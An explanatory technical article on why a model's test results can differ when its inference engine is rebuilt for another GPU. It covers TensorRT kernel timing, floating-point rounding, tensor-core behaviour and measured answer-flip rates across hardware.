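# Do AI test results carry over from development GPUs to production hardware? Hardware-dependent variation in compiled inference engines

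## Inference engines, GPUs and rounding

Developers usually test a trained AI model on one kind of graphics processor (GPU) and then run it for users on another. The model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training produced, stay the same, but the program that runs them changes with the hardware, and the arithmetic changes very slightly too. The effect is often too small to notice, but a contract or a safety sign-off may depend on it.

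Suppose a pharmacy chain has a language model that answers customers' questions. Its engineers test the model on an A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The model gets 940 of 1,000 questions right, refuses 198 of 200 dangerous requests and takes half a second to start replying. The production servers use a different NVIDIA GPU, the L40S, and somebody has to sign a statement that the test results carry over to it.

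That statement could mean at least four things. It could mean identical bits, where every number the model produces on the L40S matches the A100's number to the last binary digit. It could mean identical answers, where the numbers may differ slightly but each of the 1,200 test inputs gets the same answer as before. (A flip is a change in the answer to one input when only the stack has changed. The stack is everything that determines the computation apart from the weights and the input.) It could mean the same score within an equivalence margin, which is a tolerance the engineers fixed before testing. If they accept a loss of up to ten questions, a drop from 940 right to 934 still counts as transfer. Or it could mean the same response time.

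If two engines produce identical bits, they give identical answers and therefore get the same score. But engines with the same score can give different answers, and engines that give the same answers can still differ in their bits. For example, if thirty questions went from right to wrong and thirty others from wrong to right, the score would still be 940, but customers would get sixty answers the engineers never checked. Response time is a separate matter, since a second engine could reproduce every bit and take twice as long.

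### From weights to a running engine

A trained model consists of its weights and a graph of operations, such as multiplying two matrices, adding numbers or setting negative values to zero. The graph doesn't specify how a GPU should carry out each operation. An inference engine is the program that carries them out. Some engines choose their methods while running. Engineers produce a compiled engine in advance for particular hardware, in a separate step called the build.

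TensorRT is NVIDIA's compiler for its own GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *TensorRT Capabilities*, an engineer typically exports the model from the training software into ONNX, a common file format for graphs, and gives that file to a builder. The builder removes computations that contribute nothing, computes constants ahead of time, and reorders and merges operations. It then selects kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU. Most operations have several candidate kernels, and according to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, the builder chooses among them by timing them on the GPU at hand. It saves the finished engine to disk as a "plan" file, which the serving software loads and runs on each new input. A build can take minutes or longer, so engineers prefer not to repeat it for every customer.

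Fusion, which merges operations, accounts for a good part of the speed. For example, an image model may run a convolution (its basic filtering operation) and then set negative values to zero. If these steps run separately, the convolution kernel writes its output to the GPU's main memory, and a second kernel reads it back to zero the negative values. A fused kernel does both in one pass. NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance* lists reduced memory traffic and fewer kernel launches, which take microseconds each, among the gains. Fusion can also change the numerical results, because a value that stays inside a kernel can keep more digits than one written to memory and read back.

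All this matters more for transfer because no single engine suits every GPU. GPUs differ in ways that determine which kernel is fast. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, list the specifications of the two GPUs in the pharmacy example. The A100 has 108 multiprocessors, the units among which a GPU divides its work, and reads memory at 1,555 gigabytes a second. The L40S has 142 multiprocessors and reads memory at 864 gigabytes a second. A kernel that cuts a matrix multiplication into 108 equal pieces, one per multiprocessor, uses every multiprocessor on an A100 but leaves 34 idle on an L40S.

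So the engineers probably cannot just copy the file across. NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility* explains that, by default, a plan works only on the type of GPU that produced it. The loader rejects a plan if the two GPUs have different compute capabilities (NVIDIA's version numbers for the instruction set and features of a GPU architecture), as the A100 (8.0) and L40S (8.9) do. A portable build is possible, but it must leave out kernels that use architecture-specific instructions or need more fast on-chip memory than some GPUs have, so the engine can be slower. NVIDIA recommends building on the GPU that will do the serving. An engineer who follows this advice ends up with two engines built from the same weights, one that passed the tests and another that serves customers.

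### Number formats and the order of addition

GPUs hold most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, some give the exponent (how large the number is), and the rest, the mantissa, give its digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much the choice of format matters for language models, describes BF16 as the commonly adopted one. BF16 uses as many bits for the exponent as FP32 does, so it can hold very large and very small numbers, but it has few bits left for digits.

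| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap just above 1 | Gap from 256 to 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00003 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.25 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 2 |
| FP8 (4-bit exponent) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.125 | 32 (the format stops at 448) |

The gaps matter because the hardware rounds each result to a number that the format can hold. In BF16, the next numbers above 256 are 258, 260 and so on, so rounding can change the result of adding 256, 1 and 1.

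Going from left to right, 256 + 1 makes 257, which BF16 cannot hold. It lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule sends a tie to the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, here 256. Adding the other 1 repeats the story:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

Start with the two small numbers and nothing gets lost, because BF16 can hold both 2 and 258:

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Floating-point addition is non-associative, which means the total can depend on how the numbers are grouped, even for ordinary numbers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes an experiment with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Shuffling them 10,000 times and adding them up each time gave 102 different totals.

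A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products for every number it outputs, and the kernel determines the order. Different GPUs tend to use different kernels, so they can produce different totals from the same inputs. In *cublasSdot_v2() gives different results when running on different GPU types*, a developer posting as Icey described running into this with a program that only multiplied two lists of FP32 numbers together and summed the products. With the same inputs, the results on two GPU types differed by 0.0000152587890625 or 0.000030517578125. These are the gaps between neighbouring FP32 numbers from 128 to 256 and from 256 to 512, respectively, so for totals in those ranges the two GPUs produced adjacent FP32 numbers.

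The BF16 sum above exaggerates the rounding error on a real GPU. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) notes that matrix multiplications on 16-bit numbers typically keep the running total in FP32 and round to 16 bits at the end, although some architectures truncate a few intermediate totals for speed. With an FP32 running total, 256, 1 and 1 add up to 258 in both orders. Order can still affect the result in FP32, though. Yuan and colleagues give the example of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, whose sum has different last bits in different orders.

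When the GPU stores the total as BF16, such a tiny disagreement nearly always vanishes, because both totals round to the same BF16 number. Occasionally they round to different numbers and the disagreement grows. In FP32, for example, the next number after 257 is about 257.00003. Stored as BF16, 257 becomes 256 and 257.00003 becomes 258, so the difference grows from about 0.00003 to 2. For two neighbouring FP32 totals of this size, the chance that a rounding boundary falls between them is about 1 in 65,000. This small chance matters because a language model with eight billion weights stores something like a million sums for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it generates. Later operations then use the altered numbers as inputs.

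### From a rounding difference to a different answer

Rounding differences affect the user only if they change the model's choice. An image classifier ends its computation with a score for every label, and a language model ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, which testers like because it involves no random sampling, the engine takes the token with the highest score. The gap between the highest and second-highest scores is the decision margin.

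Cooper and colleagues write the margin as g and compare it with what they call the cross-GPU shift, the change in that margin between two GPUs:

Δ = g(GPU A) − g(GPU B)

If the leading candidate on GPU A is ahead by g and moving to GPU B reduces that lead by Δ, the choice changes when Δ is larger than g. Even small rounding errors can therefore change the choice if the lead is smaller still.

The scores are measured in nats, units of natural logarithm, so a token that leads another by 1 nat is about 2.7 times as probable. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is", and "Paris" scores 24 and the runner-up scores 18. The margin is 6 nats, which makes "Paris" about 400 times as probable. A shift of 0.06 nats reduces the margin to 5.94, and "Paris" still has the highest score.

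Yuan and colleagues give an example of a narrow margin, printing the probabilities at the point where two BF16 runs of one model on the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the model wrote "know". In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have". The lead of "know" over "have" fell from about 0.125 nats to almost zero. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so rounding a single score in that range one step differently is enough to cause a change of this size.

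The engineers happened to test on the A100, but that doesn't make its run correct and the L40S run corrupted. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the same study under its later title, makes this point about spreading a model over more GPUs, which changes the result without making it more accurate.

Cooper and colleagues measured the margins of 2.6 million token choices by three language models. The median margin was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model, so the typical choice is quite safe. But about 1% of choices had a margin below 0.1 nats, and roughly 1 in 10,000 had one below 0.001. Moving an ordinary BF16 model between GPU architectures shifted the margin by a median of 0.063 nats, which is enough to change some of the choices in that 1%. They also found that for small shifts, the share of choices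 at risk is proportional to the size of the shift. Ten times more precision therefore results in about ten times fewer changed tokens, and only bit-identical computation eliminates them entirely.

An image classifier makes one such choice per image. A language model makes one per token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a single change alters everything after it. Thinking Machines asked one model 1,000 times, with greedy decoding, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 replies agreed for 102 tokens. Then 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 wrote "New York City", and by the end there were 80 different texts. (The cause here was the varying number of requests that the server handled together, with no change of GPU, but the mechanism is the same.)

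Length therefore multiplies the risk. If each token has a chance p of changing, and the tokens are independent, a reply of L tokens has the chance

1 − (1 − p)^L

of changing somewhere. With p at 1 in 1,000, an invented figure, that comes to 2% for a reply of 20 tokens and 63% for one of 1,000. Independence is a crude assumption, but Cooper and colleagues tried the formula against their measurements and its predictions were typically about one and a half times too high, which is not bad for something so simple.

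The text of a reply can change without the answer flipping. Queens is part of New York City, so either version would serve a customer asking about Feynman equally well. For the pharmacy, a reply that swaps "know" for "have" but recommends the same dose still gives the same answer. Anyone who promises identical answers has to say whether they mean identical text or the same answer in possibly different words.

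### Deterministic and invariant

A computation is deterministic if rerunning the same input on the same stack always gives identical bits. It is invariant to a condition, such as the GPU model or the batch size (how many inputs the GPU processes together), if it gives identical bits when that condition changes. A stack can be deterministic on both the A100 and the L40S and still produce different outputs on the two GPUs every time. Running a test twice on the A100 is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether the L40S will produce the same output.

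Thinking Machines showed on a single GPU that a result can be repeatable and still depend on batch size. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave the same bits each time. Computing a single row of a matrix product alone gave a different result from computing it as part of a large batch, though each result was repeatable. The two properties are easy to confuse because so much testing depends on repeatability. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) mentions regression suites and set-ups in which one language model grades another as examples.

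NVIDIA describes a compiled TensorRT engine as deterministic, except for two kinds of layer, as long as the input and runtime environment stay the same. Even then, an input's result may change slightly if its position in the batch or the other inputs in the batch change. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Is TensorRT inference deterministic/reproducibile?*, daniel.widmann asked whether forcing the builder to pick the same kernels on two GPUs would make their outputs match, and was told that small differences might remain between architectures. NVIDIA also warns that a function in one of its matrix libraries may not produce bit-identical results from the same inputs on another architecture.

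Identical results across GPUs are possible but take longer to compute. NVIDIA now offers programmers three settings for summing a list: no guarantee, the same result on every run on one GPU, and the same result on every GPU. The third setting sorts the numbers into fixed ranges of magnitude before adding them, so the total no longer depends on the hardware, and it takes 20% to 30% longer on large inputs. The default is the second setting, which does not guarantee the same result on a different GPU.

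## How building for a different GPU changes the arithmetic

When the pharmacy's engineers rebuild their model for the L40S, the arithmetic changes even though they keep the same weights and don't request different arithmetic. This happens partly because TensorRT searches for the fastest way to do each calculation on the GPU it is building for, and partly because the circuits of two GPUs can add the same numbers differently.

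### Picking kernels by timing them

After TensorRT's builder removes unused operations and fuses others, it times several implementations, which NVIDIA calls tactics, of each remaining layer. For a fused convolution, one tactic might keep a single running total for each output number. Another might split the sum into four parts, compute them in parallel on four multiprocessors and add the results. The builder keeps the combination of tactics that makes the whole engine fastest.

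The tactic that is faster on an A100 may be slower on an L40S. For example, splitting a sum into parts saves time when multiprocessors would otherwise be idle, and the L40S has 34 more multiprocessors to fill than the A100. If the L40S build uses the four-part tactic and the A100 build doesn't, the two builds add the terms of every output in that layer in different orders.

The timings themselves aren't perfectly repeatable. NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds*, which covers version 10 of TensorRT, explains that system noise can decide which of two similarly fast implementations the builder keeps. For this reason two builds typically don't return bit-identical results, even on the same GPU. Suppose an engine has 20 layers in which the two best tactics are practically tied, and noise settles each tie like a coin toss. The chance that a second build makes all 20 choices the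 same way is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. (Some of the choices won't matter, because two tactics can happen to give the same bits.)

If the pharmacy compares one A100 engine with one L40S engine and finds 12 changed answers, the difference in hardware may not have caused all 12, because a second A100 engine might have changed some answers too. Engineers can make a later build repeat an earlier build's choices by saving them in a timing cache.

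In TensorRT 10, two tactics for the same layer can also use different number formats, which is a more serious change than reordering a sum. If an engineer allows FP16, the builder may run each layer in FP16 or FP32, whichever is faster. The engineer can request a format for a particular layer, but by default the builder issues a warning and ignores the request if another implementation is faster. The same layer could therefore run in FP32 on the A100 and in FP16 on the L40S.

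Version 11.0 mostly closed this gap. It accepts only strongly typed networks, in which the model specifies the format of every array of numbers and the builder must use it. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* for version 11.0 describes this rule but still contains an old warning that two implementations may "even run at different precisions". The warning is probably a leftover, since *Precision Control* for version 11.1 repeats the passage without those words.

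The builder probably still has some freedom over precision inside a layer. Version 11 still has a switch for TF32, a mode in which the GPU rounds FP32 inputs to FP16's precision before multiplying them. In its documentation for version 10, NVIDIA says that engineers cannot force the builder to use TF32 and that the builder can fall back to full FP32 at any time. If that is still true, a layer marked FP32 could multiply at different precisions in two builds unless the engineer turns TF32 off. To judge a claim about a TensorRT engine, a reader needs to know which version built it and who set the formats.

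### Other software, other ways to choose

PyTorch usually hands its matrix multiplications to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, which chooses kernels by fixed rules based on the shape of the matrices, the number format and the library version. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) studied these choices to find out whether an outside inspector could check what an AI server had computed. The same multiplication on the same stack always gets the same kernel, but Cankaya saw no obvious pattern in the choices and ended up making a catalogue for each GPU model. PyTorch's own compiler, torch.compile, leaves most matrix multiplications to libraries like cuBLAS by default, but has an optional mode that times candidate kernels, much as TensorRT does. Google's compiler XLA rewrites the whole graph of operations into a form specific to the hardware.

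TensorFlow, another widely used framework, has chosen its GPU convolution algorithms by timing them while the program runs. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) tested TensorFlow with fixed image models and inputs on 75 platforms, 64 with only CPUs and 11 with GPUs. The same model and input produced up to 26 different sets of scores across the platforms. The CPUs reproduced their own results every time, but 39 of 99 outputs on the GPUs changed from one run to another.

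TensorFlow timed each convolution algorithm only once, on random data, just before the first inference of a session. Traffic on the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer could change which algorithm came out fastest. In 33 runs, one P100 (an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU) used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different results. The algorithms differed in more than the order of addition. Winograd convolution, for example, first transforms the image and the filter to save multiplications, and it rounds at several extra points.

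A different algorithm doesn't always produce a different result, though. Schlögl and colleagues compared how two consumer GPUs, a GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070, ran the same model. Both used the same algorithms for the first 15 convolutions. At the 16th, they used two versions of the same matrix method, with bit-identical results. Their results differed only in the last three convolutions, where the GTX 1650 switched to Winograd and the RTX 2070 did not.

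Coarser number formats also hid some of the differences. On a set of CPUs, one model gave nine distinct results in FP32 but only three in FP16, although which CPUs agreed seemed to follow no clear pattern. Coarser formats do not remove differences caused by the choice of algorithm, so they help little on GPUs.

These experiments used a 2021 version of TensorFlow, so the failure rate of 39 in 99 probably doesn't apply today. But TensorRT makes the same kind of speed comparison between tactics during the build and saves the fastest ones in the plan file. The engine then uses those tactics until somebody rebuilds it.

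In an earlier experiment, reported in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) found that the results depended on the compute plan and not on the machine that ran it. They used TensorFlow Lite, which lets a developer prepare a compute plan on one machine and run it on another. They prepared plans on three computers, two with Intel processors and one with an AMD processor, and ran every plan on all three. Each plan gave identical results on all three computers. Plans from different computers gave different results even on the same computer, except that the two Intel plans agreed for the simplest of the three models.

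The 2021 experiment used only CPUs, which mostly follow a common standard, IEEE 754, for rounding each basic operation. The circuits GPUs use to multiply matrices don't follow that standard, so the pharmacy can't assume its test results would carry over if it used one portable plan on both the A100 and the L40S.

### What the silicon fixes

NVIDIA calls these circuits tensor cores, and AMD calls them matrix cores. A tensor core multiplies several pairs of numbers and adds all the products to a running total in one step. Software controls which numbers go in and when, but not what happens inside the circuit, and the manufacturers don't document its internal workings.

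*MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) infer how the circuits behave from their outputs. Both groups fed the circuits numbers designed to expose one feature at a time, wrote software that imitated the behaviour, and compared it with the real hardware on large sets of random inputs. Where a bit differed, they corrected the software and tried again. The random inputs were necessary. Khattak and Mikaitis found that a model of the A100 based only on the designed inputs still gave wrong bits for 15.5% of random FP16 sums.

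With BF16 inputs, an A100 tensor core adds eight products to the running total in one step. It first aligns all nine numbers to the exponent of the largest, keeping 24 binary places after the point and dropping the rest. It then adds them and truncates the sum to FP32. The H100, a newer data-centre GPU, adds 16 products at once and keeps 25 places.

One extra place can be enough to change the result. Suppose one product is 1 and four others are 2^−25 each, which is about 0.00000003. The A100 cuts off all four small products before it adds:

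1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1

The H100 keeps them:

1 + 4 × 2^−25 = 1 + 2^−23 ≈ 1.00000012

The second total is the next FP32 number after 1. The totals differ even if both GPUs run the same kernel and add in the same order, so matching kernels can't guarantee identical bits across architectures.

The table gives the values that Khattak and Mikaitis found for sums with FP32 totals.

| GPU | Compute capability | 16-bit formats: products added at once | 16-bit formats: binary places kept | FP8: products added at once | FP8: binary places kept |
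|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 7.0 | 4 | 23 | none | none |
| A100 | 8.0 | 8 | 24 | none | none |
| L40S | 8.9 | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100 | 9.0 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 10.0 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

"None" means that the GPU's tensor cores don't accept FP8. For 16-bit formats, the A100's and L40S's tensor cores behave identically. This helps the pharmacy because both GPUs' tensor cores return the same bits when given the same BF16 numbers in the same order.

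FP8 is different. Although an FP8 number has very few digits, the running total can need more than 13 binary places. Suppose the total has reached 1,024 and the next 16 products are 0.09375 each. With 13 places, the smallest step the circuit can keep next to 1,024 is 0.125, so an L40S or H100 drops all 16 products and the total stays at 1,024. A B200 gets the right answer, 1,025.5. Manufacturers accept this loss because, as PyTorch's *some matrix multiplication engines are not as accurate as we thought* explains, the circuit's chip area and power use depend strongly on how precisely it adds.

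Xie and colleagues report that the short FP8 totals on the H100's architecture have caused trouble in training. A kernel can reduce the problem by moving partial totals out of the tensor core before they grow too large. Precision also depends on which instruction the kernel uses. One of the H100's FP8 instructions converts the numbers to FP16 and then uses the 16-bit circuits, which keep 25 places. Two FP8 kernels on the same H100 can therefore differ in precision, so a test score from one is little evidence of how the other would score.

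Language models use exponentials to turn attention scores into proportions, and reciprocal square roots to keep the numbers in each layer at a steady size. IEEE 754 prescribes the exact rounding of basic arithmetic but leaves functions like the exponential to the manufacturer. NVIDIA GPUs compute these functions in special function units, using lookup tables that differ between architectures. Cankaya found the results fully repeatable, but up to two units in the last place away from the correctly rounded value.

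The compiler that translates kernels into machine instructions can also change the last digit of a result. It may merge a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction, which rounds once instead of twice.

### Which GPUs agree with each other

Cankaya ran the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in FP16 ten times on each of seven NVIDIA products, using the same 1,134-token prompt. Cankaya then measured how far apart the model's hidden states were, which are the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer. A distance of zero means identical bits.

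| | A100 (two versions) | A40 | L40S | H100 (two versions) and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (two versions) | 0 | 0.496 | 0.450 | 0.526 |
| A40 | | 0 | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| L40S | | | 0 | 0.456 |
| H100 (two versions) and H200 | | | | 0 |

All ten runs on each product agreed to the last bit. The two versions of the A100, which Cankaya rented from different cloud companies, also matched each other exactly, and the H100 matched the H200. The other distances show that the GPUs differ, but they don't show whether any answer changed, and they have no unit that would mean anything to a customer.

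The A100 and the A40 are 0.496 apart even though both belong to the Ampere architecture, so a change of architecture can't explain every difference, as Cankaya says it does. The two GPUs do have different compute capabilities, 8.0 and 8.6. If Khattak and Mikaitis are right that the tensor cores in the A100, A40 and L40S all handle 16-bit numbers in the same way, tensor cores can't explain this gap or the one between the A100 and the L40S. The most likely cause is that cuBLAS picked different kernels, though the special function units may also have contributed.

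Another of Cankaya's measurements supports this, because changing only the kernel altered the outputs on one GPU and not on another. Cankaya ran one matrix multiplication from a Qwen model with cuBLAS and with CUTLASS, a second NVIDIA library. With 8,000 tokens of input, the two libraries agreed on every output on an A100 but disagreed on 37.6% of outputs on an L40, which has the same architecture as the L40S. With 256 tokens, they disagreed on 71% of outputs on the L40. Most of the disagreements were only one or two units in the last place.

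Among these seven GPUs, compute capability was a better predictor than architecture name of which products would agree. It may not always be reliable. For example, the A30, which wasn't among the seven, has the same compute capability as the A100 but is a smaller GPU, so cuBLAS could well pick different kernels for it.

More importantly for TensorRT users, the zeros in the table may not apply to a rebuilt engine. Cankaya tested Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, two popular programs for running language models. Both mostly choose their kernels by fixed rules, so two identical A100s with the same software make the same choices. Two TensorRT builds on those A100s might choose different kernels because of the timing noise.

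A software update can also change the numbers on the same GPU. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, the hidden states shifted by 1% to 5%. Cankaya attributes this shift to new kernel choices in cuBLAS. Updating an A100 from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9, however, left every bit unchanged.

### Batch size, several GPUs and atomic additions

Engineers often test a model on one request at a time, while a production server handles many together. This changes the shape of the matrices and therefore the kernel used. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates its reply token by token (decoding). Four requests with prompts of 1,000 tokens each make a matrix of 4,000 rows during prefill, but only four rows during decoding.

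Cankaya kept one request fixed and varied the number of others in the batch. Short prompts gave different bits at different batch sizes. For prompts above about 4,000 tokens, prefill gave the same bits at every size tested, apparently because the library used the same kernel for all of them. During decoding, neighbouring sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave the same result, but less often as the text grew longer. Changing the content of the other requests never changed the result. A few developers now use batch-invariant kernels, which remove the dependence on batch size.

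Splitting a model over several GPUs can change its numerical results, depending on how it is split. With pipeline parallelism, each GPU computes some of the layers and passes the results on. Cankaya ran a Mistral model this way on one, two and four A100s and got identical bits, as expected, since the additions inside each layer don't change. With tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of a single layer. Where they share a sum, each GPU computes a part and the parts are added at the end, which can change the order of addition. A model with 60 gigabytes of weights fits on one 80-gigabyte A100 but needs two 48-gigabyte L40S cards, so a change of GPU can force a change in the order of addition because of the card's memory size rather than its arithmetic.

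In all these cases, the same stack and batch size still give the same bits on every run. Atomic additions are the exception. They let many threads (parallel strands of work on the GPU) add their results to one memory location without overwriting each other, in whatever order the threads finish. That order depends on factors such as which threads are waiting for data and how fast the chip is running, so the same input can give different bits from one run to the next on the same GPU.

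Cankaya found run-to-run variation in only one place, a set of kernels that unpack weights compressed to integers. The model Qwen3 8B, compressed with the GPTQ method, gave repeatable results when vLLM used the Marlin kernel. With Marlin switched off, vLLM fell back on a kernel with atomic additions, and the model's token probabilities changed from run to run. A production GPU that doesn't support Marlin could cause the same fallback, so a model that was deterministic in development would become nondeterministic in production.

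Cankaya also ranked the causes roughly by size. Number format and compression come first, followed by the software that computes attention (the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones), and then the GPU model. Batch size, tensor parallelism and whether the model is in prefill or decoding come last. As part of the evidence, Cankaya moved a model between an A100 and an H100 while also changing one setting. The figures below show the resulting difference divided by the difference from changing the GPU alone. A figure near 1 means that the extra change added little to the difference caused by the hardware.

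| Setting changed along with the GPU | Prefill | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit compression method (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention software | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 17 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Tensor parallelism over 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | 0.90 | not given |

The first row is a little unfair, because AWQ and GPTQ round the weights differently and so produce two slightly different models. The second row is more useful to the pharmacy. If its serving software uses different attention kernels on the L40S, that may affect the results five or ten times as much as the new GPU does. The figures near 1 mean that the effect of batch size would be hard to see after a change of GPU, not that batch size is harmless.

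### Rounding order, number handling and defects

Differences caused by the order of addition start small, in the last digits of a sum. They can grow as they pass through the layers, up to the few per cent that Cankaya measured between CUDA versions, and they can change a close decision. They don't turn an ordinary number into zero or infinity, but two other kinds of difference can.

Two GPUs can produce different results because they treat the same number as having different values. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) used designed and random inputs to find several examples in AMD's data-centre GPUs. The MI210 and MI250 treat subnormal 16-bit numbers as zero. Subnormal numbers lie between zero and the smallest number that a format can hold at full precision, which is about 0.00006 in FP16. If an activation of 0.00005 is multiplied by a weight of 1,000,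 most GPUs compute about 0.05, but an MI250 computes 0. The older MI100 and the newer MI300X both keep subnormal numbers, so even moving from one AMD GPU to another can change the result.

In BF16, this happens only below about 10^−38, so it will probably never affect a deployed BF16 model. Training is more sensitive, and Xie and colleagues cite earlier reports that the MI250's architecture has harmed it in this way. *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024), a comparison of NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, points out that subnormal numbers can also cause reproducibility problems in combination with compiler optimizations.

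Results can also differ for very large numbers. On an MI100, two equal and opposite BF16 products that are too large for FP32 cancel to zero. An MI250 converts each product to FP32 before adding, so it returns NaN ("not a number"), which can spread through every later layer.

NVIDIA GPUs and the MI300X use different variants of the FP8 format with a 4-bit exponent. NVIDIA's has a maximum value of 448, while the MI300X's, called FNUZ, has a maximum of 240. Their exponent biases also differ by one, so the eight bits that represent 1 on an L40S represent 0.5 on an MI300X. Serving software therefore has to convert weights stored in NVIDIA's variant before using them on an MI300X. Otherwise, nearly every weight will be half as large as it should be.

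The two manufacturers' GPUs also round differently. NVIDIA's tensor cores cut off the extra digits when they produce an FP32 total, while AMD's matrix cores round to the nearest FP32 value. Cutting off digits always moves the total towards zero, so the errors add up. Rounding to the nearest value causes errors in both directions, so some of them cancel. In simulated matrix multiplications with 16-bit inputs, Khattak and colleagues found consistently larger errors for NVIDIA's B200 than for three generations of AMD GPUs, and the gap grew as the sums got longer.

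AMD's MI300X rounds some intermediate values downwards, which affects positive and negative numbers differently. Xie and colleagues warn that this can cause notable errors and biases under certain conditions, but Khattak and colleagues saw no pronounced effect in their tests because the rounding usually happened far beyond the digits that mattered.

The remaining kind of difference is a defect, where a compiler or a kernel computes the wrong thing. Cankaya mentions that cuBLAS 12.0 corrected an error in computing certain gradients on Ampere GPUs. Gradients matter only in training, so the error wouldn't have affected the pharmacy's customers. But a fault in the compiler for Google's TPU chips did affect users of Anthropic's Claude in 2025, when it made some models pick the wrong tokens. A defect can cause an error of any size. It may also be in a kernel that only the L40S build uses, or only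 at certain batch sizes, and then testing on the A100 won't run it.

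## How often image models give different answers on another device

Changed labels are easiest to count in image classifiers, because each image gets a single label. In *Demystifying TensorRT* (2021), Shafi, Rai and colleagues ran an early, direct test of compiled engines on two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are small computers with a built-in GPU used in cameras, robots and cars. The Xavier NX has six multiprocessors, and the more expensive Xavier AGX has eight. For each of four classifiers, they built three TensorRT engines on each board and compared the labels that the six engines gave to the same images.

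Engines from different boards running ResNet-18, a small and popular classifier, disagreed on 359 to 380 of 60,000 predictions, or about 0.6%. That total matches the size of the study's set of deliberately corrupted photographs, which had 20 images from each of 100 categories for each of 15 kinds of noise at two strengths.

The error rate was nearly the same on both boards. On 5,000 clean photographs, ResNet-18 got 35.9% wrong on the AGX and 35.76% wrong on the NX, a difference of seven images. On the corrupted photographs, the boards' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points at either noise strength, or about 12 images in 30,000. Some flips must have cancelled out, and others probably replaced one wrong label with another, since the model got 87% of the noisiest images wrong.

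Shafi and colleagues worry about cameras that read number plates and issue fines. If two boards read 0.6% of plates differently, which drivers get fined depends partly on which board the camera uses.

### The baseline flip rate

Engines built on the same board also labeled some images differently. The table gives the number of images, out of 60,000, on which two engines differed. Each range covers every pair of engines that Shafi and colleagues compared.

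| Model | One engine from each board | Two engines from the AGX | Two engines from the NX |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 422 | none reported | none reported |
| ResNet-18 | 359 to 380 | 183 to 243 | 0 to 105 |
| VGG-16 | 438 to 451 | 0 to 269 | none reported |
| Inception-v4 | 288 to 485 | 296 to 497 | none reported |

For Inception-v4, rebuilding the engine on the AGX changed about as many labels as switching boards did. The second AGX engine disagreed with the first on 461 images, but with the NX engines on only 288.

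To tell whether a change of hardware caused any flips, engineers need the baseline flip rate, which is the share of inputs that flip when they rebuild or rerun the engine on the same hardware. For Inception-v4, the flip rate averages 0.60% between boards and the baseline on the AGX averages 0.70%, so there is no sign of a hardware effect. AlexNet's rebuilds apparently gave the same answers as each other, but every pairing across the boards differed on exactly 422 images, so the change of board seems to account for all of those flips. ResNet-18 is between these two cases, with a flip rate of 0.61% between boards and a baseline of 0.36% on the AGX and 0.12% on the NX.

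Subtracting the baseline from the rate between boards gives only a rough estimate of the hardware effect, because some images are sensitive to both a rebuild and a change of board. The baseline also needs more than two builds. Two of the three VGG-16 engines on the AGX agreed on every image, while the third disagreed with both on 269 images. Comparing only the two that agreed would have given a baseline of zero.

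Shafi and colleagues chose two boards with the same GPU architecture, Volta, so that both would use the same basic instructions. The pharmacy therefore can't use their results to estimate how much variation a change of architecture would add.

### Small differences in probability

*Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*, a follow-up audit by the same group (Shafi, Pandit and colleagues), repeats the 2021 counts for rebuilds, though it calls the Inception model v3 instead of v4. It also examines the images whose labels flipped. In one ResNet-18 comparison, the two engines' probabilities for the predicted labels differed by only 0.001 to 0.007. The audit found no mismatches in the top-5 comparison, because the label one engine chose was always among the other engine's five most probable labels. These flips were close calls, as expected from the decision margin.

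That may be reassuring when a system shows users a list of suggestions, but less so when it acts on the first label, because the second most probable road sign can mean something quite different.

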